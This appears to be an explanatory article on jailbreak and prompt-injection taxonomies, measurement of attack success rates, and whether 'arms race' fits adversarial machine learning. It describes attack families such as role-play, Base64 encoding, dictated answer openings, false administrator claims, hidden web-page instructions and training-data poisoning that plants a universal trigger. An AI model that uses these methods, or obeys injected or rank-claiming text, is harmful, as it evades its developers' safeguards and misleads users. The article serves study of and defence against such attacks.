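# Jailbreak taxonomies and the arms-race model of adversarial machine learning

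## What is a jailbreak, and what does calling the contest an arms race claim?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Chat assistants refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, and some users look for wordings that get the help anyway. Developers then change the model or add checks around it, and users look for new wordings. Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness belong to the same attack family, even if their wording differs. Researchers have published many taxonomies (sorting schemes) to keep track of the techniques.

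Jailbreaks are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. The field is older than chatbots. In 2004 its researchers were already working out how spammers could evade learned spam filters. People who write about the field often call the contest between attackers and defenders an arms race, a phrase also used for rival states building up weapons and for predators and prey evolving against each other. Calling the contest an arms race implies more than one claim, and whether the phrase fits depends on what those claims are.

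### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model learns to refuse requests only after pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The network picks up general abilities from this text, including some the developer would rather not offer, because the text covers subjects such as writing malware.

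Developers then train the network on much smaller sets of examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a common sequence. The chat model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, the chat model learns to refuse such requests. The unwanted abilities can survive this training, and attackers try to reach them.

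The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, usually adds a system prompt before the conversation, with written instructions about what the assistant is for and what it should avoid. The model receives these instructions through the same channel as the user's message, so nothing outside the text firmly separates commands from material to work on. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

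Developers can also add separate models, called classifiers, that sort text into categories, here acceptable and unacceptable. One classifier may check the user's message before the chat model reads it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Fortune (2025) covered OpenAI's decision to release some of its own classifiers openly, including their weights, the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told the magazine that this would help attackers as well as defenders, since anyone with the weights can look for the classifiers' weak spots.

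A second layer of defense helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through both, but if the layers miss the same attacks, 10% do. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems can share failures with the models they monitor, so the figure for any pair of layers probably lies between the two.

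Safeguards, meaning everything a developer uses to prevent misuse, also include monitoring accounts. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's description of how it prepared the model GPT-6 Astra for release, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection and disruption of threats, which can work across many conversations after the fact. OpenAI also treats accounts that it rates as higher risk more cautiously. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal training, a classifier may still catch it, or the user may lose the account.

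### Who attacks whom

Suppose a developer has trained a book-club assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader jailbreaks the assistant by saying the ending is for a scene in a school play, which gets it to name the murderer. The contest is between the user, here the reader, and the developer.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that override those of its operator or user. It is direct when the user does it. For example, a furniture shop, the operator, sets up a chatbot to talk about garden chairs. A user types that the shop's instructions no longer apply and asks for a limerick, and the chatbot writes one.

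In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in outside content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a hotel owner hides an instruction on the hotel's website for any AI model to praise the breakfast. When a traveller asks an assistant to summarise the site, the summary praises the breakfast. The attacker is now a third party, and the user is the victim.

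People mix the words up. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The categories do overlap, because "jailbreak" describes what the attacker gets and "injection" describes how the instructions get in. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, yet they also list jailbreaking among the techniques available to an indirect injector. The difference matters for defence because a developer can close the account of a user who keeps jailbreaking its model, but an indirect injector like the hotel owner doesn't need an account.

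### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers use a threat model to state their assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a model is safe against jailbreaks has no definite meaning, because a defence that works against an amateur using a chat window may fail against a laboratory with a copy of the model's weights.

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including its weights, and can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send messages and read replies. An attacker with grey-box access has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because some attacks that researchers develop on open models also work on closed ones.

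A static attack is fixed before the attacker sees the defence, while an adaptive attack changes in response to it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks under white-box access, because a tester who knows the defence can aim at it directly. But a black-box attacker who reads a refusal and rewords the request is also adapting. Testing a defence only against static attacks makes it look stronger than it is. In the same taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have a history of publishing defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

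Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that each work across many harmful requests. Once someone discovers one, many people who could not have found it themselves can use it. A technique that also works on other models is called transferable, which is a separate property.

### Why success rates mislead

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). A researcher runs an attack on each of a list of harmful requests, and a human or automatic judge decides whether the model's answer counts as a success. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ASR is the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and many studies count a request as broken if any one attempt on it worked.

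With enough attempts, almost any attack looks strong. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts and 98% over 392.

The 392 comes from a published comparison. One team reported that its method, which varies how a model samples its words, scored 89% on a version of Meta's Llama 2 where a rival method scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% was based on the best of 392 answers per request, and the 31% on a single answer. They also took the plain requests from another study, of 17 jailbreak methods, and put each to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high randomness setting. The plain requests scored 83%, while the best purpose-built jailbreak in that study had scored 88% on the same model. Different judges produced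 the two figures, so the five-point gap means little, but there is little evidence that an attack is effective if it doesn't clearly outperform repeating the plain request.

The judge can matter even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight known attacks against three small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download): Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used 50 harmful requests and three automatic judges:

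- Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, gives each answer a risk score.
- A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, follows the scoring instructions of an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets 1 to 5 for specificity ($s$) and 1 to 5 for how convincing it is ($c$), combined as $(s+c-2)/8$, and a score above 0.5 counts as success. Under that formula an answer needs at least 7 of the 10 available marks.

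| Attack (150 request–model pairs) | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Request sent unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack translates a request into a language that safety training may barely have covered. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching, with 144 successes in 150, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 4. Under the Qwen3 judge, it did worse than sending the request unchanged, even though it had four tries per request and the unchanged request had one. The researchers read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. Those answers may explain the gap between the two counts, because they don't refuse the request but don't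 help with it either.

In the nested-fiction results, the classifier found no successes where the Qwen3 judge found 56, so we can't simply call the Qwen3 judge strict and keyword matching lax, and recommend strict judges to everybody. Nobody in the study checked the judges against independent human labels, so the disagreement shows that at least some of these numbers are poor guides to harmful help, but not which ones.

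Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 each unchanged request a hundred times, at an ordinary randomness setting. With one try per request, all three judges had found a 0% success rate. With a hundred tries, keyword matching put the rate at 100%, the classifier at 80% and the Qwen3 judge at 50%. One author, reading the answers informally, estimated about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. If the lower figures are roughly right, refusal training had made harmful answers rare for many requests without ruling them out, and one refusal is weak evidence of safety. It is unclear how far this applies to commercial systems. The models were small, the researchers ran the full experiment once, and they claim no statistical significance.

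Judges can also distort a comparison between two models while looking equally accurate on both. A judge has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes it catches, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If the real success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

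Even when humans label the answers, researchers have to decide what counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six automatic judges with human labels, counts "partially successful" answers as successes. Counting them as failures would give a lower success rate for the same transcripts. The test requests may also not all be harmful. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, the list of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy.

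### Three claims inside "arms race"

To call the contest an arms race is to claim that each side responds to the other, that both sides improve, and that the contest has no end. Each of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Calling the contest an arms race claims at least that each side changes because the other side changed. This is easy to document for defenders. OpenAI says it used intensive automated red-teaming (attacks a developer runs on its own system to find flaws) for GPT-5.6, a predecessor of Astra, and improved its safeguards' coverage of the universal jailbreaks it found. These attacks came from OpenAI's own testing, so a defender can respond to attacks that no outsider has yet tried.

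Improvement is harder to establish. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also cites external testing. These results are decent evidence that one defender got better at one set of tests, but they don't show how Astra fares against attacks that people write after studying it, or whether attackers have improved as well. The arms race is an escalation if both sides make lasting gains. In cycling, old attacks and defences come back into use as the other side shifts, and neither side gains anything lasting, just as two observant rock-paper-scissors players respond to each other without improving.

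Both sides can also improve without responding to each other. Burglars can get better drills and locksmiths better steel because toolmaking has advanced, even if neither trade has looked at the other. Similarly, a more capable language model might help attackers write prompts and also follow its developer's rules more reliably, without either side reacting to the other.

The claim that the contest has no end is partly a claim about what defenders can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical results implying that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Even if so, this shows only that some vulnerability will remain. Attackers could still give up if finding it took more effort than the resulting help was worth, and the mutual improvement would then stop. A contest can also go on forever without either side improving. For example, if a model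 gives harmful help once in a hundred tries and its developer never changes it, a patient user can keep getting through by repeating the same request.

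## On what principles are attacks on machine learning classified?

To tell whether attackers are inventing new techniques or rewording old ones, we need a rule for when two attacks count as the same. Suppose one user asks for forbidden help in French and another asks for it in the voice of a pirate. These are the same attack if we classify by the attacker's goal, but different attacks if we classify by the prompt's wording. Researchers have proposed many such rules. The older ones are based on the attacker's position and goals, and most of the newer ones on the prompt or the model.

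### Three axes for attacks on a classifier

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their example a network intrusion detection system, which learns from past traffic to label each new event on a network as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks on such a system along three axes:

- Influence is what the attacker can touch. A causative attack tampers with the training data and so changes what the system learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the system already makes.
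- Specificity is how particular the attacker is. A targeted attack aims to get one chosen intrusion through, while an indiscriminate attack aims to get any intrusion through. Most attacks lie somewhere in between.
- The security violation is the kind of damage. An integrity attack makes the system label an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes unusable and its administrator may switch it off.

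In a fuller version, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that the axes are independent, so two options on each give at least eight classes of attack. It illustrated the classes with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to advertise watches might first send harmless messages containing the words of the advertisement in a different order. If the filter retrains on those messages, it learns to treat the words as innocent, and the advertisement gets through. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer disguises the advertisement and leaves the filter's training alone. An availability attack could serve a merchant who wants a security system to block customers from reaching a competitor's web shop.

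These axes can also be expressed as a formal game, in which the attacker chooses or alters data and the defender chooses how to train the classifier. Influence determines the order of moves, since only a causative attacker can act on the training data. The other two axes determine the costs. Let $C(x, y, \hat{y})$ be the defender's cost when the classifier gives the label $\hat{y}$ to an item $x$ whose true label is $y$. In an integrity attack, the cost is high when $y$ is hostile and $\hat{y}$ is benign. In an availability attack, it is usually high when $y$ is benign and $\hat{y}$ is hostile. A targeted attack concentrates the high costs on a few values of $x$, while an indiscriminate attack spreads them over many.

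In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues also used the axes to propose defences, though they called this part of their work speculative. Against causative attacks, they proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated rules during training and so gives attackers less to exploit with planted examples. Against exploratory attacks, they proposed hiding information about the classifier. For some targeted attacks, they suggested adding some randomness to where the classifier draws the line, because an attacker targeting one particular item needs to know exactly where the line falls.

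We can place a jailbreak in this scheme by treating the model's decision to help or refuse as a classification. In nearly every jailbreak, the user gets the model to accept a harmful request without altering its training data, which makes the jailbreak an exploratory integrity attack. But Vassilev and colleagues describe causative jailbreaks, in which attackers poison the training data so that a particular word or phrase later works as a universal jailbreak. The scheme can't separate a role-play prompt from a translated one, because it was designed to distinguish kinds of attacker, and the same attacker could use both.

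### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade or so, described attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. This framework includes the Barreno axes, with specificity and security violation under the goal and influence under capability. By then, researchers more often called causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory ones "evasion".

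Under goals, Biggio and Roli list a third security violation, privacy, for attackers who want to extract information about the system, its users or its data. They also list error specificity, which is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label. A spam filter with two labels can be wrong about a message in only one way, but an image classifier may have hundreds of labels. An attacker might want it to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign in particular, or for anything other than a stop sign. Some researchers had started to call attacks that seek a particular wrong label "targeted", a word Barreno and colleagues had used for attacks on particular items. An attack that makes every sign look like a speed limit sign is therefore targeted in the later sense, but Barreno and colleagues would call it indiscriminate.

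Knowledge gets the most careful treatment. Biggio and Roli write it as

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features the classifier looks at, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the learned parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker has to estimate or replace. A white-box attacker knows all four. A typical grey-box attacker has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$: they know the features and the algorithm, collect similar data, train a substitute classifier on it, and develop attacks on the substitute. A black-box attacker has four hats, but they still know something. They know what task the classifier performs, and they need some idea of which changes could affect it. For example, if a malware detector judges programs by how they behave when they run, an attacker gains nothing by inserting code that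 never runs.

Capability also includes limits on what the attacker can change. Someone disguising malware, for example, has to keep it working. Jailbreaks have a similar constraint, because a disguise that garbles the request may get a useless answer. Once an engineer has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, finding the strongest attack becomes an optimisation problem, and the engineer can test the system against the solution before releasing it.

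### What generative models added

The taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, extends this line of work. NIST published an early draft in 2019 and replaced it in 2023 with a draft of the document now called AI 100-2. The current edition (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three are close to the headings in Biggio and Roli. The type of system is either predictive, like a spam filter, or generative, like a chat model.

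For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse to the three attacker goals of breaking availability, integrity and privacy. An attacker with this goal wants to get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. When a chat model writes a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords), the service keeps running and no private data leaks. One could call the email an integrity violation, as we did above with the Barreno axes, because the developer intended the model to refuse. NIST's own index of attacks also has an entry for "misaligned outputs" under integrity. But integrity is an awkward fit, since the email may be excellent work and the person it harms may never have used the model. I therefore think generative models made the new goal a sensible addition, though not a strictly necessary one.

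Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave the harm unspecified in this goal. They argue that the same techniques often get around restrictions on different kinds of misuse, so researchers can classify the techniques without saying what the attacker does with the answers. An earlier edition called the category "abuse". In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev said the name was changed to cover a wider range of exploits and match other standards.

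Generative models also gave attackers a new capability, which Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. It is the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read while working, as with the hotel owner's hidden instruction about breakfast. The predictive half of the taxonomy includes control over the items a classifier judges, but this is not quite the same. A chat model's input can have several authors at once, so attackers' capabilities have to be classified by whose part of the input they control.

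The 2025 edition gives attacks identification numbers, which Vassilev has said other documents can use to cite particular attacks and companies can use to build compliance-checking products. Prompt injection has one number but appears under all four goals, because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private data or get forbidden help. Under misuse, the index lists only prompt injection, but the taxonomy's diagram also includes fine-tuning circumvention, in which an attacker trains the refusals out of a model.

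MITRE ATLAS, another widely used reference, is a public knowledge base from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. It is organised by the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a system to doing damage, and includes case studies. A security team can use it to reconstruct an incident or plan a rehearsal. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes short, widely used rankings of the risks in applications built on language models, which help developers with limited time decide what to address first. The rankings mix kinds of attack, design mistakes and bad consequences, which does little harm in a checklist, though it would be a defect in a taxonomy.

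### Six ways to sort attacks on language models

The general schemes put most jailbreaks in the same one or two boxes. People who study jailbreaks need finer divisions, and they have used at least six principles to make them:

- the surface form of the prompt, for example whether it is a story, a translation or a piece of code
- the method of generation, meaning whether a person, a search algorithm or another language model wrote it
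- the attacker's access to the model
- the weakness that the attack exploits
- the stage of training in which that weakness arose
- the kind of harm the attacker intends, such as a particular class of cyber-attack

Published schemes often mix these principles. Vassilev and colleagues first divide attacks in which the user prompts the model directly by how they are generated: attacks found by optimisation, attacks written by hand, and automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another and a judge scores the results. They then divide the handwritten attacks by the weakness they exploit, which is either competing objectives (the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe) or mismatched generalisation (safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do). Below that, they divide by technique, and many of the techniques are named after surface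 forms such as role-play, encodings and uncommon languages. The scheme works well as a reading guide, but it is flawed as a classification because it puts role-play under handwritten attacks, and a model can write a role-play prompt too.

An attacker's access can be hard to label because control over a model and knowledge of it are separate scales. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without showing them its weights. Vassilev and colleagues count this as model control, since the customer can change the model's parameters, but the same customer may know little more about the model than a black-box attacker does. Recording only "black-box" would leave out this attacker's ability to retrain the model.

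Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sort jailbreaks by where in training the weakness came from. They picture everything a model learned from as regions on a map. The largest region is the pretraining text. Inside it are two smaller regions, helpful answers and harmful answers, which come from the preference examples that developers train on later. Each answer has a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and some answers score high on both. The map gives three weaknesses:

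- Competing objectives come from the overlap between the helpful and harmful regions, where training pushes the model towards answering and towards refusing.
- Mismatched generalisation comes from the parts of the pretraining text that the preference examples never reach. The model learned about these subjects but not how to behave when someone asks about them.
- Lack of robustness comes from parts of the harmful region with too few examples, where small changes to a request can be enough to stop the model refusing.

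A fourth category, mixed attacks, covers attacks that combine at least two of the other three. The scheme also labels each attack as white-box or black-box and divides the categories by type of input, such as text or images.

Peláez-González and colleagues use "stage" differently from NIST's taxonomy. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by when it happens, so a user who types a jailbreak into a chat window attacks at deployment. Peláez-González and colleagues classify the same jailbreak by when the model acquired the weakness, which was months earlier, during training. The two taxonomies would assign a poisoning attack to the same stage, but they would differ on almost every ordinary jailbreak.

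The map makes it easier to think about causes, but it would be hard to use for measurement. Mismatched generalisation means the training data has no examples covering a request, while lack of robustness means it has too few. An outsider who finds that a model answers harmful requests in some obscure format can't tell which failure is responsible without seeing the training data, which developers rarely publish. Even with the data, the outsider would have to decide how similar an example must be to the request to count as covering it.

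The last principle is to classify attacks by purpose, regardless of technique. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) sort prompts by which of 14 classes of cyber-attack they serve, such as phishing or malware, and criticize earlier taxonomies for relying mostly on surface form or method of generation.

### One attack in four schemes

In a hypothetical attack, a user wants a phishing email that a chat model would normally refuse to write. The user has a second model prompt the chat model, over several turns, to play a character who would write such an email. The table shows how four schemes classify this attack and, for each scheme, a change to the attack that would change its classification.

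| Scheme | Where the attack lands | A change that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, targeted, integrity | The attacker also plants examples in the training data |
| Vassilev and colleagues (prompting techniques) | Automated red teaming | A person writes the same messages |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Competing objectives | The messages also use a language that safety training missed |
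| Hossain and colleagues | Phishing | The user wants malware instead |

The third placement follows from the definitions because the role-play presents harmful help as the helpful thing to do. With the unusual language included, the attack would count as mixed. The fourth placement extends the scheme slightly, since Hossain and colleagues study only single-message attacks. Their label can still apply because it depends on the underlying request, not on how the user presents it.

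The four categories are independent in that each change in the right-hand column alters the attack's category in only one scheme. Knowing that an attack is automated, for instance, doesn't help us determine whether the user wanted phishing or malware.

If a person writes the messages, the attack in the second row is classified instead under handwritten methods, then competing objectives, then role-play. The target model receives the same words in both cases, so a transcript alone isn't enough to classify the attack. Crescendo, an attack that works over several turns, is a real example. It began as a manual technique, and its inventors later automated it with another language model. Vassilev and colleagues file it under automated red teaming.

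None of the four labels indicates that the attack took several turns, although someone whose filter checks each message separately would want to know that first.

A single tree can't easily represent all six principles. Even if each had only three options, there would be $3^6 = 729$ combinations, too many for a useful tree. The alternative, which Barreno and colleagues used in 2006, is to label each attack separately on every axis. This loses no information when an attack combines techniques, but the person labeling it often won't know some of the details, such as who wrote the prompt or what the training data covered.

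### What each principle is good for

Engineers building a product get the most from goals, access and capabilities, because these are the parts of a threat model they can act on. The furniture shop's chatbot reads only what customers type, so its engineers can ignore attackers with resource control, but the engineers of a travel assistant that reads hotel websites have to consider them. If the shop starts retraining its chatbot on customers' conversations, it also has to consider causative attacks. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that a system that keeps learning gives an attacker repeated chances to shape what it learns, and that gradual tampering may be hard to notice.

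Classifying attacks by the weakness they exploit is more useful to researchers because it lets them make predictions. If two attacks exploit the same gap in safety training, then training that closes the gap for one should also help against the other, even if the prompts look nothing alike. If it doesn't help, the attacks probably don't belong in the same category. The stage of training at which a weakness arises also suggests where to fix it. More training examples in neglected languages might fix mismatched generalisation, but they seem less likely to fix a conflict between helpfulness and safety, which can arise even in a language that the examples cover thoroughly.

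For someone building a detector, the natural choice is to classify attacks by surface form. A classifier that screens incoming messages has only text as input, and it can learn what encoded text or role-play usually looks like without any theory of why the attack works. But surface form is also what an attacker can change most easily, so a detector trained on prompts that use a pirate persona may not recognise the same request when the persona is a wizard.

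Classifying attacks by how they are generated helps defenders estimate the resources an attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues note that automated red teaming requires only the ability to send queries, and no person has to refine the attempts, so a defender should expect many variants from little effort. Optimisation methods that compute with a model's weights require access to those weights, or to those of an open model on which to develop the attack. Publishing a model's weights therefore matters a great deal for some attacks in this group and hardly at all for others.

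People who decide which successful attacks to deal with first care most about the intended harm. They may reasonably treat the same role-play technique as urgent when it produces working malware and as low priority when it produces rude poems. A list of cyber-attack classes covers only part of what they need, since it has no category for other harmful requests, such as those about poisons. The classes also don't measure how bad a particular answer is, because a clumsy phishing email and a superb one get the same label.

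## Which families of jailbreak and prompt injection do the taxonomies recognise?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) identifies two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the NIST taxonomy and many others build on them. The first is competing objectives, where helping conflicts with refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation, where refusal training doesn't reach a skill that the model has. Later researchers divided jailbreaks into more families, many of which are versions of these two failures. Prompt injection doesn't fit either category well, because it results from how a model receives text, not from how it learned to refuse.

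### How training produces the two failures

A jailbreak exploits competing objectives when refusing the prompt would go against most of what the model learned from predicting text and following instructions.

Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. In simplified form, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)].$$

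Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $r(x,y)$ is the preference model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$, the version before this stage, and $z$ is ordinary pretraining text. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms. The reward for refusing comes mainly through $r$, while the other terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. If that behaviour favours an answer strongly enough, these terms can outweigh the reward for refusing. A bigger model with the same objective has the same trade-off, so Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove it.

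They tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 requests based on the developers' own red-teaming. One attack dictates how the answer must begin. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favours following it, and a refusal would be unlikely to follow an eager opening in pretraining text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of the requests (22%), but to only 2 (6%) when the researchers used a neutral greeting as the opening. Another attack, which rules out the usual wording of refusals, succeeded on 8 requests (25%), and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. These counts are small, and dictating the opening did not work on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Still, if GPT-4 had simply failed to recognise the harm in a request, the way its answer began should have made little difference.

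Base64, a standard code that turns computer data into plain letters and digits, is the study's clearest example of mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 from its pretraining text, but its refusal training probably contained nothing like it. When the researchers encoded the 32 requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3%, but it seems not to have understood the code, since the researchers marked 91% of its answers as unclear and it also failed on a harmless encoded request. GPT-4's ability to read Base64 therefore made it easier to attack. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

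The best attack in the study combined several simple techniques and got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the requests and from Claude v1.3 on 81%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that combinations may work because they fall outside the range of safety training, even if the model has learned to resist each part. Both models are long obsolete. Wei and colleagues also couldn't inspect the models' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Peláez-González and colleagues still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis in 2025.

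Detectors seem to handle attacks based on competing objectives better than those based on mismatched generalisation. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 19 earlier jailbreak detectors and credited 18 with covering the first kind, but only 10 with covering the second. They were promoting their own detector, so the ratings aren't neutral. But the gap makes sense, because many detectors look for signs of a harmful request inside the model, and those signs may be missing if the model never learned to connect an encoded version of the request with harm.

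### Seven families of jailbreak

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, merged earlier classifications into seven families, each defined by the main way its attacks get past safeguards. They refined the scheme with a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions. Their nine tasks included eliciting biased statements and extracting a secret word from the system prompt. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand, often assigning several techniques to the same conversation.

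Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, present in 51% of the conversations. The user asks the model to play a character, or sets the request in a story, a game or a supposed research project. Developers want models to write villains and discuss crime, so they can't just train that ability away. Refusal training on blunt requests may not carry over to a story, and the message that reaches an input filter resembles one a novelist would send. A classifier that checks the answer does better, because working instructions are just as useful when a fictional character recites them. Training a model to refuse suspicious role-play is cruder. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the role-play attack that did best on GPT-4 scored 75% there and 0% on Claude v1.3, but Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format.

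In privilege escalation, the user claims special rights, such as an administrator's, or says that the model's restrictions no longer apply. Giarrusso and colleagues also include formatting that imitates a command, such as writing in capitals. The model can't check any of this, since the operator's genuine instructions also reach it as text. The natural defence is to keep permissions out of the conversation by having ordinary software check who has logged in and decide what they may do. Developers can also train the model to ignore a user's claims about rank.

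Persuasion works because models learn from human dialogue, in which a good reason or enough pressure often changes the reply. Giarrusso and colleagues list appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency, as well as threats and repetition. I doubt that repetition always counts as persuasion, because asking again can work by chance, as the repeated trials on Llama 2 showed.

Safeguards struggle with persuasion because some reasons should change the answer. A nurse may have a good reason to ask about dangerous doses, but a classifier can't confirm that the user is a nurse. One defence is to judge the request without its justification. In back-translation, a model reads a draft answer, guesses what request would have produced it, and refuses if that request is unacceptable. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), tested this on six commercial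 models. It cut the average success rate of 16 attacks from 26.5% to 4.6%. It also cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 78.5 percentage points, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains too little information to reconstruct the question. Scores on two open-ended tests fell by more than 50 points, so the tested setup would be too damaging for most products.

Cognitive overload covers prompts that bury a request among other tasks, break it into pieces, recast it as a maths or coding problem, or surround it with a lot of text. A filter that checks each piece separately may miss the request, so the defence has to check the assembled result. Giarrusso and colleagues attribute the family to limits on the model's computation and attention. But Wei and colleagues classify distractor tasks as mismatched generalisation, on the theory that refusal training rarely includes requests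 in this form. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Shorter and simpler inputs should help an overloaded model even without new training, whereas developers should be able to fill a training gap with examples, without changing the inputs.

Encoding and obfuscation attacks are the clearest example of mismatched generalisation. They keep a request's meaning but change its appearance, through misspellings, paraphrase, codes or an uncommon language. Filters that look for particular words fail first. Better defences translate the input into plain text before checking it, or use a screening model that can read everything the main model can. The attacks can also backfire. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests but to an average of only 25% across 16 attacks that rewrote them, partly because some of the disguises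 confused it.

Goal conflict is the family closest to competing objectives. The user adds demands that are hard to reconcile with a refusal, for example about how the answer should begin or which earlier instructions to ignore. Each demand can be harmless by itself, so a filter that looks for harmful topics has little to detect. Wei and colleagues also suggest that once the model has started answering, its pretraining strongly favours continuing over abruptly reversing. Developers can train the model to stop partway through an answer, or run a classifier on the answer as it is generated, but both leave the underlying conflict in place. Removing it might mean teaching a model about safety from the start of pretraining, a possibility Wei and colleagues raise.

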